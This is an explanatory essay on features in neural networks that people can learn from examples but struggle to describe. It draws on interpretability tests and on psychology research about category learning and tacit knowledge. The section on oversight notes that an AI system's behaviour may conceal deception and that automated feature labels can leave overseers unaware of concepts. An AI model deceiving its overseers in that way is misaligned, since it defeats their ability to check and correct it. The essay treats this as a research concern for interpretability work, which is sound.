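# Concepts in AI models that people can learn from examples but cannot describe, and what they mean for oversight

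## What does it mean to learn a concept from examples without being able to state it?

An artificial neural network learns a task, such as recognising what a photograph shows, by adjusting millions of internal numbers to improve its answers. It also comes to respond to many properties of its input that nobody chose in advance. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, try to identify these properties and usually describe each one in a short phrase in ordinary language. But for some properties, people who have looked at a few examples can pick out new ones, yet struggle to say what the examples have in common.

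*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows such a case, taken from an earlier experiment on image-recognition networks. A person sees a panel of photographs that strongly activate one unit of the network, a panel that hardly activates it at all, and two new photographs. The person then picks the new photograph that also activates the unit strongly, a task format that goes back to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Choosing correctly is easy, but what the strongly activating photographs have in common is "hard to articulate".

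In this example, the weakly activating photographs show that the unit is not a corn detector, so a person can reject the wrong candidate without having learned anything about the right one. Someone who picks correctly but cannot explain the choice may have tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person acts on but cannot state, or may have worked by elimination. Telling the two apart takes some vocabulary and a stricter test.

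### Activations, features and exemplars

When a network processes an input, each of its neurons computes a number called its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Some neurons can be interpreted individually. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions the curve detectors that vision networks reliably develop. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can encode more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space, nearly at right angles to the others, so that every neuron helps encode many properties.

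Before anyone calls a concept indescribable, they need to be fairly sure that it is a single concept. A person shown a mixture of cats and cars will fail to say what the examples have in common because they have little in common.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes a layer's activation vector *a* and rewrites it as a weighted sum of learned directions,

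*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where *m* is much larger than the number of neurons and almost all the weights *f* are zero for any given input. One way to get so many zeros is to penalise large weights during training, alongside errors in the reconstruction. Another is to keep only a fixed number of them. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues gave most of their networks 7,680 directions and let 38 be active for any one patch of an image. The weighted sums captured between 71% and 90% of the variation in the original activity, so some of what a network computes falls outside the directions altogether.

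Each direction is a candidate feature, and its weight *f* on an input is the feature's activation for that input. A feature's exemplars are the inputs with the highest activations, which a person looks at to learn what the feature responds to.

Researchers disagree about whether "feature" should cover things that nobody understands. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for representations of human-interpretable concepts, although they add that a concept in general "need not admit a natural human description". *Toy Models of Superposition* considers defining features by their interpretability, then moves away from that definition because it seems important to allow for features that people might not understand. The wider usage is more helpful here. If a feature is any unit or direction that responds to some property of the input,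 we still have to find out whether people can grasp that property and whether they can state it.

### Two tests that can disagree

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) turned these two questions into experiments. It used clusters of photographs drawn from two networks, SeLa and MoCo, which had learned without human labels. In the first experiment, participants saw ten photographs from a cluster and two new ones, and chose which of the two belonged. In the second, participants judged the same pairs from a short text instead of the ten photographs. Each participant did at most one such task per cluster per day, so that nobody could learn the cluster from the pairs themselves.

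The same two tests work for a feature, since the inputs that activate it above some threshold also form a set. A feature is learnable from examples if people who have seen examples can predict its response to new inputs. It is describable if a short text lets someone who has seen no examples make the same predictions. Both are two-option forced-choice tests, so random guessing scores 50%.

Neither test requires a definition. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) points out that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions. Requiring such conditions would make most ordinary nouns indescribable. The tests measure only what a reader can do with a description, not whether it sounds right to the person who wrote it.

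Language-model research already uses something close to the second test. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, summarise the usual procedure for labelling millions of features. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses that description to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and the feature is scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This tests whether the feature can be described well enough for a model to use the description. The procedure doesn't test whether people can learn the feature from the passages themselves, so a low score could mean either that the feature is meaningless or that it is hard to put into words.

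The results of both tests also depend on which wrong answers people have to choose among. When Laina and colleagues drew the second photograph from the most similar cluster instead of at random, accuracy from examples fell from 99.2% to 74.8%, even for the MoCo clusters that best matched a single everyday label. When the alternatives are easy to rule out, a loose description can pass for a complete one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives an example from sparse autoencoders trained on text. Across 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter, the unit for a letter matched the plain human concept only 5% of the time. Most often, it covered nearly everything that belonged to the letter but was 2.7 times as large. That made it closer to "the letter near the start" than to the letter itself, a difference that ordinary held-out scores don't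 show.

A feature or cluster can pass both tests, fail both, or pass just one. One cluster in the 2020 study consisted of photographs of babies, and people could both learn it from examples and recognise it from a description. The standard list of labels for those photographs has no entry for babies (the most common label in the cluster was "bassinet"), but the description still worked because everyone knows the word "baby".

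The opposite case is the patterns behind adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Bereska and Gavves report an interpretation on which these changes contain features that the network uses but people cannot see. If that is right, neither examples nor a verbal hint would help a person learn them.

Some clusters are easier to convey in words than by example. Laina and colleagues mention one such cluster, "low quality photo". A viewer shown ten blurred pictures of unrelated things would probably look for a common object until given that description.

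The remaining concepts are those that people can learn from examples but not from a description. Two clusters in the 2020 study nearly qualify. One seemed to hold objects made of felt, and the other objects with a black circle in them. People could recognise both easily, while the captioning program labelled them "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee". But the researchers described them well as "felt material" and "black circle". The program failed because its training captions had seldom mentioned textures and patterns. Better candidates are clusters for which even human descriptions work less well than examples, though the difference is a matter of degree.

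### How much a description keeps

A simple calculation puts a number on that degree. Take some invented figures. People who have seen a feature's exemplars score 85% on the forced-choice test, people who have only a description score 60%, and guessing scores 50%. The exemplars are then worth 35 points above chance and the description 10, so the description keeps 10/35, or about 29%, of what the exemplars teach. In general, with *E* for the score from exemplars, *D* for the score from the description and *G* for guessing,

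share kept = (*D* − *G*) / (*E* − *G*).

The 85% figure is realistic. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), participants averaged 85.1% on features from one well-known vision network. The 60% figure is only there to illustrate the arithmetic.

Real figures are less dramatic. The table applies the formula to results from Laina and colleagues, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The "least pure" clusters are those whose photographs were most scattered across the labels of ImageNet, a large collection that people have sorted into 1,000 categories.

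| Set of photographs | Description | From examples | From description | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | category name | 99.0% | 95.6% | 93% |
| Least pure MoCo clusters | written by people | 89.8% | 78.3% | 71% |
| Least pure MoCo clusters | written by a program | 89.8% | 83.7% | 85% |
| Least pure SeLa clusters | written by people | 71.8% | 84.2% | 157% |

Even a proper name works slightly less well than examples, perhaps because some readers do not know what an "admiral" looks like (in ImageNet it is a butterfly). A share above 100% means that words worked better than examples. For MoCo clusters of medium purity, scores from examples and from human descriptions differed by at most about three points, so in this experiment descriptions did much worse than examples only for the most heterogeneous groups.

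The formula's result is only as accurate as its value for guessing. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues repeated the task from the opening example but replaced the exemplars with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, presumably because they could still rule out candidates that resembled the weakly activating panel. If guessing actually gave 60% for both groups in the invented example, the description would keep nothing. If only the exemplar group had a weakly activating panel, guessing would give 60% for that group and 50% for the other, and the description would keep 10 points out of 25, or 40%. An experimenter therefore has to measure guessing separately for each group. The problem affects the table less, since participants in the 2020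 study saw no panel of negative examples.

### Four claims about what cannot be said

People who say a concept "cannot be put into words" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

People who say a concept cannot be stated may mean that no single word exists for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) mentions the Dutch *gezelligheid* and the Korean *jeong*, neither of which has an equivalent English word. Anyone can check this kind of claim by asking speakers or consulting a dictionary. The claim has few implications, because a phrase may still describe the concept. The same paper explains *gezelligheid* as a sense of warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in company. Lacking a word is an inconvenience, in the way that speakers of a language without the word "house" could still describe houses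 but would find it laborious to talk about a houseboat.

A stronger claim is that no short description exists. To test it, researchers could set a maximum length, collect descriptions from many people and machines, and check whether readers of the best one still do clearly worse than people who saw exemplars. Since the claim covers every possible text of that length, an experiment can only show that a search failed, and one good description would disprove the claim. The table shows how easily a search can miss a better description. On the least pure MoCo clusters, the human descriptions kept 71%, while those from a rather crude captioning program kept 85%, so anyone who had tested only the human descriptions would have overestimated the loss.

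The claim may instead be that a particular person has learned the concept but cannot describe it. Testing this requires both that person's choices on new inputs and a measure of how well other people do with that person's written description. Asking them whether they could describe the concept is a poor substitute. In the 2026 study, participants were most confident when describing the features of a network called DINOv2, but their descriptions agreed with one another less for DINOv2 than for any of the other five networks. Even solid evidence about one person supports few conclusions about the concept itself, because a better writer might be able to describe it.

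Finally, the claim that no description is possible at all is literally false of any feature in a digital network, because the network's weights and arithmetic are a finite text that specifies exactly when the feature responds. Hewitt and colleagues call this computation "as much a program of its behavior as one could hope" and observe that nobody regards having it as understanding. They also accept that any concept may have a description in natural language, though it might be long and cumbersome. The claim worth defending is that no text exists that a person could take in and use. No number of failed attempts at description would establish this. It would take an argument about the limits of human readers, for example that the property depends on differences too fine for anyone to see.

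Most of the evidence concerns the middle two claims, and it supports "hard to describe so far" much better than "impossible to describe".

### Why the gap matters for oversight

Oversight of AI means people's ability to check what a system is doing and to correct it. Part of the hope for interpretability is that overseers could look inside a system instead of relying only on its behaviour, which may conceal deception. But with millions of features per layer, nobody can study the exemplars of each, so in practice overseers read labels written by a language model. In the invented example, people who had only the description predicted the feature correctly 60% of the time, but could have reached 85% by looking at its exemplars. Overseers who rely on labels are in the same position, and they can't tell from a label that anything is missing. The harm depends on which features lose the most when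 they are put into words. Random losses would make overseers' understanding less accurate overall, while losses concentrated in concepts that are important to the system and foreign to its overseers would leave them unaware of those concepts, which Barez and colleagues say researchers have so far explored least.

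## How can examples teach something that no short sentence conveys?

People who have seen examples of a feature can judge a new input by comparing it with the examples they remember, without first working out what those have in common. Psychologists have built mathematical models of this idea, which show how someone could sort new cases correctly without having a rule to report.

### Sorting by similarity

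Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an influential early version, the context model, in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky later extended it to things that vary continuously. In an exemplar model, a learner stores each training example together with its category, but stores no summary of the category. Faced with a new item *x*, the learner chooses category A with probability

P(A) = (summed similarity of *x* to the stored A examples) / (summed similarity of *x* to all stored examples).

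Similarity falls exponentially with the distance *d* between two items, so that *s* = *e*⁻ᵈ. Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988) calculates distance by adding the differences on each dimension when people can easily attend to the dimensions separately. Adding these differences is equivalent to multiplying the similarities on each dimension, so a large mismatch on one dimension makes two items dissimilar however well they match on the others. Most new items are therefore classified mainly by their nearest examples. Fuller versions, such as the one in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, also weight each dimension by how much attention the learner pays to it.

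In an invented example, a learner has seen six striped discs, three from each of two categories. The stripes vary in width and angle, which the table gives in arbitrary units. The new disc has width 6 and angle 8.

| Stored disc | Width | Angle | Distance from new disc | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| A | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| A | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.1353 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.00005 |
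| B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0.0183 |

The similarities to A add up to 0.138 and those to B to 0.021, so the learner chooses A with probability 0.138/0.159, or 87%. This is correct because category A contains the discs whose angle number is higher than their width number, but the learner doesn't need to notice that rule. Rules that use only width or only angle would do worse. "Narrow stripes are A" fails on this disc, whose stripes are wider than those of any stored A. "Steep stripes are A" fails on a disc with width 1 and angle 2, which the learner correctly puts in A, again with probability 87%. If someone asked the learner for its reason, a truthful answer would be that the new disc looked like one of the old ones.

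Exemplar models can also reproduce behaviour that looks like abstraction. In a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, people learned to assign descriptions of club members to one of two clubs. Afterwards, they were most certain about the most typical member of each club, although they had never seen either description during training. Other psychologists took this as a sign that people had stored something more abstract than the examples. Nosofsky fitted a version of the exemplar model with a single adjustable number, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's classification ratings and 0.94 with their ratings of which descriptions they had seen before. The fit shows that participants could have given these ratings without a rule, but they may still have had one in mind, since the clubs did follow a rule that could be written down.

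### Categories without a usable rule

F. Gregory Ashby, W. Todd Maddox and others compare two kinds of category to find out whether people can learn where simple rules fail. People can learn a rule-based category by explicit reasoning, and the best rule is often easy to say, for example "thin stripes". In an information-integration category, they do best only if they combine two or more dimensions that have no common unit before deciding. Stripe width and angle are a standard pair, since nobody can say how many degrees of tilt matter as much as a millimetre of width.

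Ashby and Crossley (2010), in *Interactions between Declarative and Procedural-Learning Categorization Systems*, trained 22 students on such a category, using 1,200 striped discs over two days and giving feedback after every answer. The best rule based on a single dimension would have been right 74% of the time. On the second day, a strategy that combined both dimensions fitted 16 students' answers better than any simple rule did. If guessing scores 50% and a perfect learner scores 100%, the best one-dimensional rule gives 24 of the 50 points above chance, or 48% of what the examples could teach.

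The formulas that generated the discs imply an exact description of the category. A disc belongs to A when its angle in degrees is greater than 27 × (*f* − 0.25), where *f* is the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field. This description is short and complete, but a viewer without measuring instruments can't use it. A richer vocabulary would not help, because the obstacle is what people can judge by eye.

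An easy rule can also make the rest harder to learn. Ashby and Crossley gave other students hybrid categories, in which a simple rule suited some discs and the rest required combining width and angle. In one version, the simple rule alone was right almost 90% of the time. Across two experiments, only 2 of 53 people appeared to find the best strategy, and in the first experiment most seemed to use simple rules. Someone who reads an adequate label before looking at a feature's examples might also stop learning, though nobody in these experiments received a label. The evidence about strategies is indirect, because Ashby and Crossley inferred them by fitting models to people's answers. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) report in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* that recent research has found this method to have poor validity.

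Psychologists disagree about what happens in the learner's head. The best-known theory with two learning systems, COVIS ("COmpetition between Verbal and Implicit Systems"), holds that an explicit system tests rules in working memory while an implicit system gradually links what a person sees to a response. The theory says the implicit system needs prompt feedback because the brain's trace of the image and the response soon fades. If that is right, delaying feedback should harm information-integration learning but not rule learning.

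Edmunds and colleagues tested the effect of delayed feedback by giving some participants feedback after every answer and others only after every six. Participants categorized dot-filled rectangles that varied in size and dot density. With delayed feedback, final accuracy fell from 82% to 71% on an information-integration category, which depended on both features together, but only from 85% to 84% on a rule about size alone. These averages exclude people who failed to learn, including eight of the 24 in the information-integration group with delayed feedback, so they probably understate the harm.

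Critics had objected that a rule about one dimension is simply an easier task. Edmunds and colleagues compared the information-integration category with a two-part rule ("short, upright lines belong in category A"), using lines of varying length and angle. Delay harmed both about equally, which supported the critics. But when the researchers went back to the dotted rectangles, delay lowered information-integration accuracy from 84% to 70%, and accuracy on the two-part rule only from 76% to 72%. A repeat of the experiment gave almost the same figures. Neither COVIS nor the critics' account readily explains why the type of image should matter so much.

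People do learn these categories from examples, but researchers disagree about how. Ashby and Maddox, in *Human category learning 2.0*, write that many researchers now accept the evidence for multiple learning systems, whereas Edmunds and colleagues consider the debate far from settled. If a separate implicit system learns these categories, people's explanations may describe a rule that they tried and abandoned. If there is a single explicit system, as the critics suppose, careful questioning should reveal more of what they learned.

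### Why examples need shared assumptions

Similarity explains how people use examples, but not why a few are enough. If inputs have four yes-or-no properties, there are 16 possible inputs. A rule assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Each labelled example rules out half of the rules that remain, so a learner that considers all the rules equally likely must see all 16 inputs to single out one. After 15, two rules remain, and they give different answers for the last input. A learner with no prior assumptions therefore can't generalise from the examples it has memorised to new inputs.

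Now suppose that 1,000 of the rules have a short name, so a rule picked at random has about a 1.5% chance of having one. If the right rule has a name, a learner who considers only the named rules needs about ten examples instead of 16, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. If it doesn't, and the names are scattered at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one wrong named rule fits all ten examples. Anyone who writes a label after looking at ten examples runs a similar risk of finding a phrase that fits by luck.

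Examples have no advantage over sentences in this calculation, since anyone could write out the 16 answers as a list. People still learn better from examples because they can take in 16 pictures more easily than 16 clauses, and because they assume from the start that things that look alike belong together.

For that assumption to help, the teacher and the learner have to be choosing among roughly the same candidates. An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows what happens otherwise. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before *t* is therefore also grue. If the teacher means grue and the learner thinks of green, no number of emeralds shown before *t* will reveal the misunderstanding, but the two will disagree about every emerald first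 examined afterwards.

Someone who had grown up with "grue" and the matching word "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to mention a time to define green, so we can't dismiss grue just because its definition mentions one. Goodman argued that people prefer "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions. On that view, the assumptions that make examples informative come partly from the history of a language. A neural network has a different history, so what it has learned may differ from the human guess on inputs that the examples don't cover.

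### Easily named features are easier to learn

If vocabulary affects which candidates people consider, they should learn faster from examples whose relevant features have names. Zettersten and Lupyan tested this in seven experiments, reported in *Finding categories through words* (2020). In the first, 50 people sorted discs with three coloured segments into two categories and received feedback after each answer. The colour of one segment determined the category. Half of the participants saw colours such as blue and orange, each of which more than 80% of people in a large online survey had given the same name. The other half saw colours whose most common name accounted for less than 10% of answers. The later experiments changed the colours or replaced them with shapes.

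| Features that made up the categories | Accuracy, easy to name | Accuracy, hard to name |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 84.0% | 67.7% |
| Same colours, different ones decisive | 82.7% | 75.0% |
| Same colours, each person sorting both kinds | 76.3% | 61.9% |
| New colours, equally easy to tell apart | 77.6% | 65.5% |
| Irregular shapes | 85.9% | 68.3% |
| Irregular shapes, equally easy to tell apart | 81.5% | 66.3% |
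| Tangram figures, upright or rotated | 72.2% | 64.4% |

The last experiment is the best controlled. Tangrams are figures made of simple geometric pieces, and a figure that people readily call a duck or a camel becomes hard to name when rotated. Both groups saw the same shapes, so differences in complexity can't explain the result. The gap between the groups was smaller than in most of the other experiments. Zettersten and Lupyan acknowledge that nameable figures may be easier to learn because they mean more to people, but doubt that meaning helps independently of naming.

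How the names help is less clear. Participants may have silently repeated "red" as they sorted, or a lifetime of using the word may have changed how they see the colour. When Zettersten and Lupyan repeated one of the experiments with a mild verbal distraction, the advantage of nameable colours did not shrink, which fits the second explanation better. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, a brain-imaging study, also fits it better, because it challenges the idea that people rely on language while sorting objects. Names may also change the strategy people choose. In *The Effects of Feature Verbalizablity on Category Learning*, Brashears and Minda found that people doing a video-game task relied on rules more often when the features were easy to describe.

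The coloured discs posed a mild version of Goodman's problem. A learner could go by the one decisive colour, or by whichever category matched at least two of the three colours, and both strategies gave the right answer for every training disc. Training scores alone were therefore not enough to tell which strategy a person had learned. In *Nameability Supports Rule-based Category Learning in Children and Adults*, Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues added new discs for which the two strategies gave opposite answers.

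In that later study, adults averaged 95.8% with easily named colours and 87.3% with hard-to-name ones, after twice as many training trials as in the original experiment. Children aged four to six showed a weaker effect, which became clear only towards the end of each round of training. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better on the hard-to-name categories, although this correlation may partly reflect other differences between the children.

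These results suggest that concepts that are hard to name are also harder to learn from examples. Features that people can learn but not describe may therefore be rarer than if the two abilities were unrelated. But in the first two experiments, 34 of the 50 people with hard-to-name colours still got at least six of the last eight trials right. Each category in these experiments depended on a single feature, so they provide little evidence about information-integration categories, for which naming each dimension might help less.

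Even meaningless words can make learners' judgments of similarity more alike. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) had students match unfamiliar shapes of two visibly different kinds, and some students also heard the nonsense words "talp" and "gek". When the students later arranged the shapes by similarity, those who had heard the words produced arrangements that were more alike. The words marked which shapes belonged together without describing them, so the result is encouraging for proposals to invent new words for machine concepts.

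### What is hard to say depends on the language

*Differential Ineffability and the Senses* (Levinson and Majid, 2014) defines ineffability as the degree to which perceptions or concepts are hard to put into words. Researchers can measure it by how much speakers agree on what to call something. Quartz's *How well you can identify colors, sounds, and tastes depends on where you come from* quotes an example from Asifa Majid in which nine people name a shade of green. If seven say "green", one "teal" and one "moss-colored", the shade is easier to describe than if each answer gets three votes.

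A common measure, Simpson's diversity index, is the chance that two of the answers, picked at random, are the same:

*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of answers and *n*ᵢ the number of people who gave answer *i*. It comes to 0.58 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

English speakers agree more on how to describe colours, shapes and sounds than smells, textures and tastes, but Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, found no ranking of the senses that held across languages. Smell was hard to describe in most of them, and some of the variation followed what each culture cared about. Zettersten and Lupyan reanalysed the colour data from 20 of these languages and found that the colours that are easy to name in English are often different from those that are easy to name elsewhere. The correlation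 between how easy colours were to name in English and in the other language was 0.56 for Cantonese, about zero for Yurakaré and −0.19 for Umpila.

Failing to describe a concept in English is weak evidence that it is indescribable, since speakers of another language may have a word for it. Lupyan and Zettersten, in *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, add that any language can develop colour words if its speakers need them, though this may take decades or centuries. They also set out the opposing view that people form concepts first and attach words to them later. If that is right, English speakers could already have the concept of a smell that they can't name. Lacking the word would limit what they can tell others, but not what they can learn.

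### Is "like this one" a description?

Some philosophers would deny that such a concept is beyond words. Gareth Evans pointed out that people can tell apart far more shades than they have colour concepts for, which seems to show that experience is richer than concepts. In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell replied that a person looking at a shade can say "that shade". The phrase expresses a concept, he argued, as long as the person can still recognise the shade for at least a short time after the sample is gone. Sean Kelly objected that people often can't recognise a shade later, even when they can tell it apart from another side by side.

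A feature people have learned from exemplars meets McDowell's condition more easily than a fine shade does, because they can recognise it in new images. Someone who points at the exemplars and says "like these" has, in his sense, stated the concept. But the statement is useless to a reader who can't see the exemplars, so it would fail the test for a describable feature. Even a listener who can see them faces Goodman's problem, because the exemplars resemble any new image in some respects and differ from it in others. "Like these, and unlike those" is more informative, provided the contrasting images differ from the exemplars in the relevant respect.

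## Can knowledge that people cannot state be put into words after all?

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was a face, which people can pick out from thousands of others without being able to say how. He also noted that police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness. Polanyi accepted that witnesses could convey much of what they knew this way. But he argued that they had still known more than they could tell before they saw the pictures, and that they couldn't explain how they matched the pictures to their memory.

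In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from stating it. People could write down relational tacit knowledge but haven't, because they want to keep it secret, misjudge what others need to hear, or haven't noticed that they know it. In the early 1970s, Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser and found nobody who had succeeded using published papers alone. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of the human body. A formula for keeping a bicycle upright exists, but riders can't calculate fast enough to follow it. Collective tacit knowledge comes from taking part in a society. Cycling through traffic requires it, since riders and drivers constantly guess each other's intentions. Collins thought that nobody knows how to write this kind down.

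The students' ability to sort striped discs by width and angle is somatic, because an exact formula exists but viewers can't apply it by eye. A feature that nobody has described yet could be of any kind. If it is relational, someone who asks the right questions should be able to produce a usable description.

### Sorting letter strings without knowing the rules

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber began a series of experiments that seemed to show people learning rules unconsciously. He used an artificial grammar, which is a diagram of points joined by arrows that each carry a letter. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit spells out a grammatical string. For example, a grammar used in the experiments in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) has the letters M, R, T, V and X and allows VXVT but not VXXV.

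People study grammatical strings, usually without being told that there are rules, and then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. According to *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia*, people in most experiments sort about 60% to 80% of the strings correctly but can't report the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously worked out the structure of the grammar. Others suggested that people were comparing new strings with remembered ones, as exemplar models would predict.

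Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that people simply remember which letters occur next to each other. They gave 59 students 20 whole strings to study for ten minutes, and gave another 30 students only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The second group had no chance to learn the grammar, or even which letters may begin a string. Once the researchers excluded test strings that began with an illegal letter, the two groups did about equally well. The students who studied whole strings sorted 59.3% correctly, and those who studied pairs sorted 61.0%.

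In a second experiment, the main groups all studied whole strings, and the test included two types of ungrammatical string. Some contained a pair of letters that the grammar never produces, and others contained only permitted pairs, with one in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau scored people by the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they wrongly rejected, so guessing would score 0. The average was 19.6 for strings with a forbidden pair but only 7.0 for strings with a misplaced one. People who had studied random strings scored even lower than 7.0, so the students had learned a little more than a list of pairs. Much of this extra knowledge seemed to be about how strings begin.

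People's knowledge of pairs might still be unconscious, so a third experiment tested whether they recognise them. After studying the strings, 58 students rated how sure they were that they had seen each of the 25 possible pairs. The researchers then calculated how well each student would have sorted strings by rejecting any that contained an unrecognised pair. On the test strings from the first experiment, this strategy would have scored 18.9, while the students in that experiment scored 17.2. The researchers set how sure a student had to be for a pair to count as recognised so as to match how often people rejected strings, not how often they were right.

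This account has a harder time explaining why people can still sort strings better than chance when an experimenter replaces all the letters with new ones, since knowing the old pairs should not help directly. In a follow-up article, *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, Perruchet and Pacteau accept that this may involve real abstraction. But they argue that the abstraction may happen during the test, while people are consciously looking for a correspondence, and so may not be unconscious.

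### Recognising the reason is easier than writing it down

These experiments show that people could access much of what they had learned when asked about it, but not that they could have written it down unprompted. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey compared the two explanations, unconscious grammar and conscious rules, in a study of 50 students, *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*. They asked students to underline the part of a string that made it grammatical or cross out the part that made it ungrammatical. These marks predicted the students' judgments well. But a student who crosses out the T in MVRTR might think that T never occurs, that it can't come fourth, or that RT is a forbidden pair, so an experimenter still has to work out what the mark means.

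In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) compared two ways of asking people what they had learned. People's judgments of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how well they sorted whole strings, but the rules they reported freely were not. An experimenter who asked many narrow questions could therefore have assembled a better description than the learners gave.

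Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989) asked learners to stop from time to time and explain to an unseen partner how to sort the strings. The partners, who had only these explanations, did better than chance but worse than the learners. The explanations therefore conveyed part of what the learners had learned from the examples.

Critics argue more broadly that interviews often miss conscious knowledge. In *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems*, David Shanks and Mark St. John (1994) set two conditions for calling knowledge unconscious. The questions must concern the information people used, and they must be sensitive enough to pick up everything people are aware of. Asking about the grammar fails the first condition if people went by letter pairs, and asking for a general explanation at the end of the experiment may fail the second. In *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious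 States and Brain States*, Dulany (2011) adds that a full set of rules may be more than people can remember by the time an interviewer asks. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and Shanks (2014) also wanted researchers to use reliable measures and to ask as soon as possible after each judgment. They reviewed several areas of decision research and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence.

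Zoltan Dienes and colleagues addressed the problem of timing in 1995 by asking people after each string how confident they were. People sorted strings better than chance even when they said they were guessing. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023) found the same with medical images. Twenty students trained for about 45 minutes to recognise four types of disease in microscope images of skin. They then saw each image for half a second, called it normal or abnormal, and said whether they knew or were guessing.

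The researchers measured accuracy with *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), which separates the ability to detect something from a general tendency to say yes:

*d*′ = *z*(share of abnormal images called abnormal) − *z*(share of normal images called abnormal),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0. On the usual assumptions, a *d*′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct in a forced-choice test. When DiGirolamo and colleagues' students said that they knew, their *d*′ was 1.44, equivalent to about 85%. When they said that they were guessing, it was 0.68, equivalent to about 68%. They gave the second answer for 45% of images, and they were no worse on images that they had not seen in training.

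"Guessing" may mean only that someone has a weak hunch and prefers not to call it knowledge, so critics would not accept this as proof of unconscious learning. Dienes and Ryan Scott (2005) distinguished judgment knowledge, which is knowing that a string is grammatical, from structural knowledge, which is knowing what makes it so. A native speaker often has only judgment knowledge and can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing which rule it breaks. People who say they are relying on intuition have conscious judgment knowledge but, if their report is accurate, no conscious structural knowledge. Dulany objects to crediting them with unconscious structural knowledge when their conscious judgments can explain their behaviour.

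The distinction between judgment knowledge and structural knowledge matters more for the two tests of a feature than whether the knowledge is called "unconscious". Someone can pass the test of learning from examples with judgment knowledge alone. To write a description that works for other people, they need structural knowledge, or an interviewer who can reconstruct it from their judgments.

### A one-page guide to chick sexing

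Chick sexing is perhaps the skill best known for being impossible to explain. Hatcheries that supply egg producers want to separate females from males on the first day, since males eat costly feed and lay no eggs. Professional sexers can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey repeats one sexer's remark, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." He notes that the skill interests philosophers because it looks like knowledge without a justification, and psychologists because people learn it but can't observe themselves using it.

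Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what chick sexers see. For almost two decades, Irving Biederman had occasionally studied a published set of 18 photographs of chicks' genitals without working out how the sexes differ. He and Shiffrar then watched the work of Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in each photograph. When they compared the circled regions, they saw that a bump the size of a pinhead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

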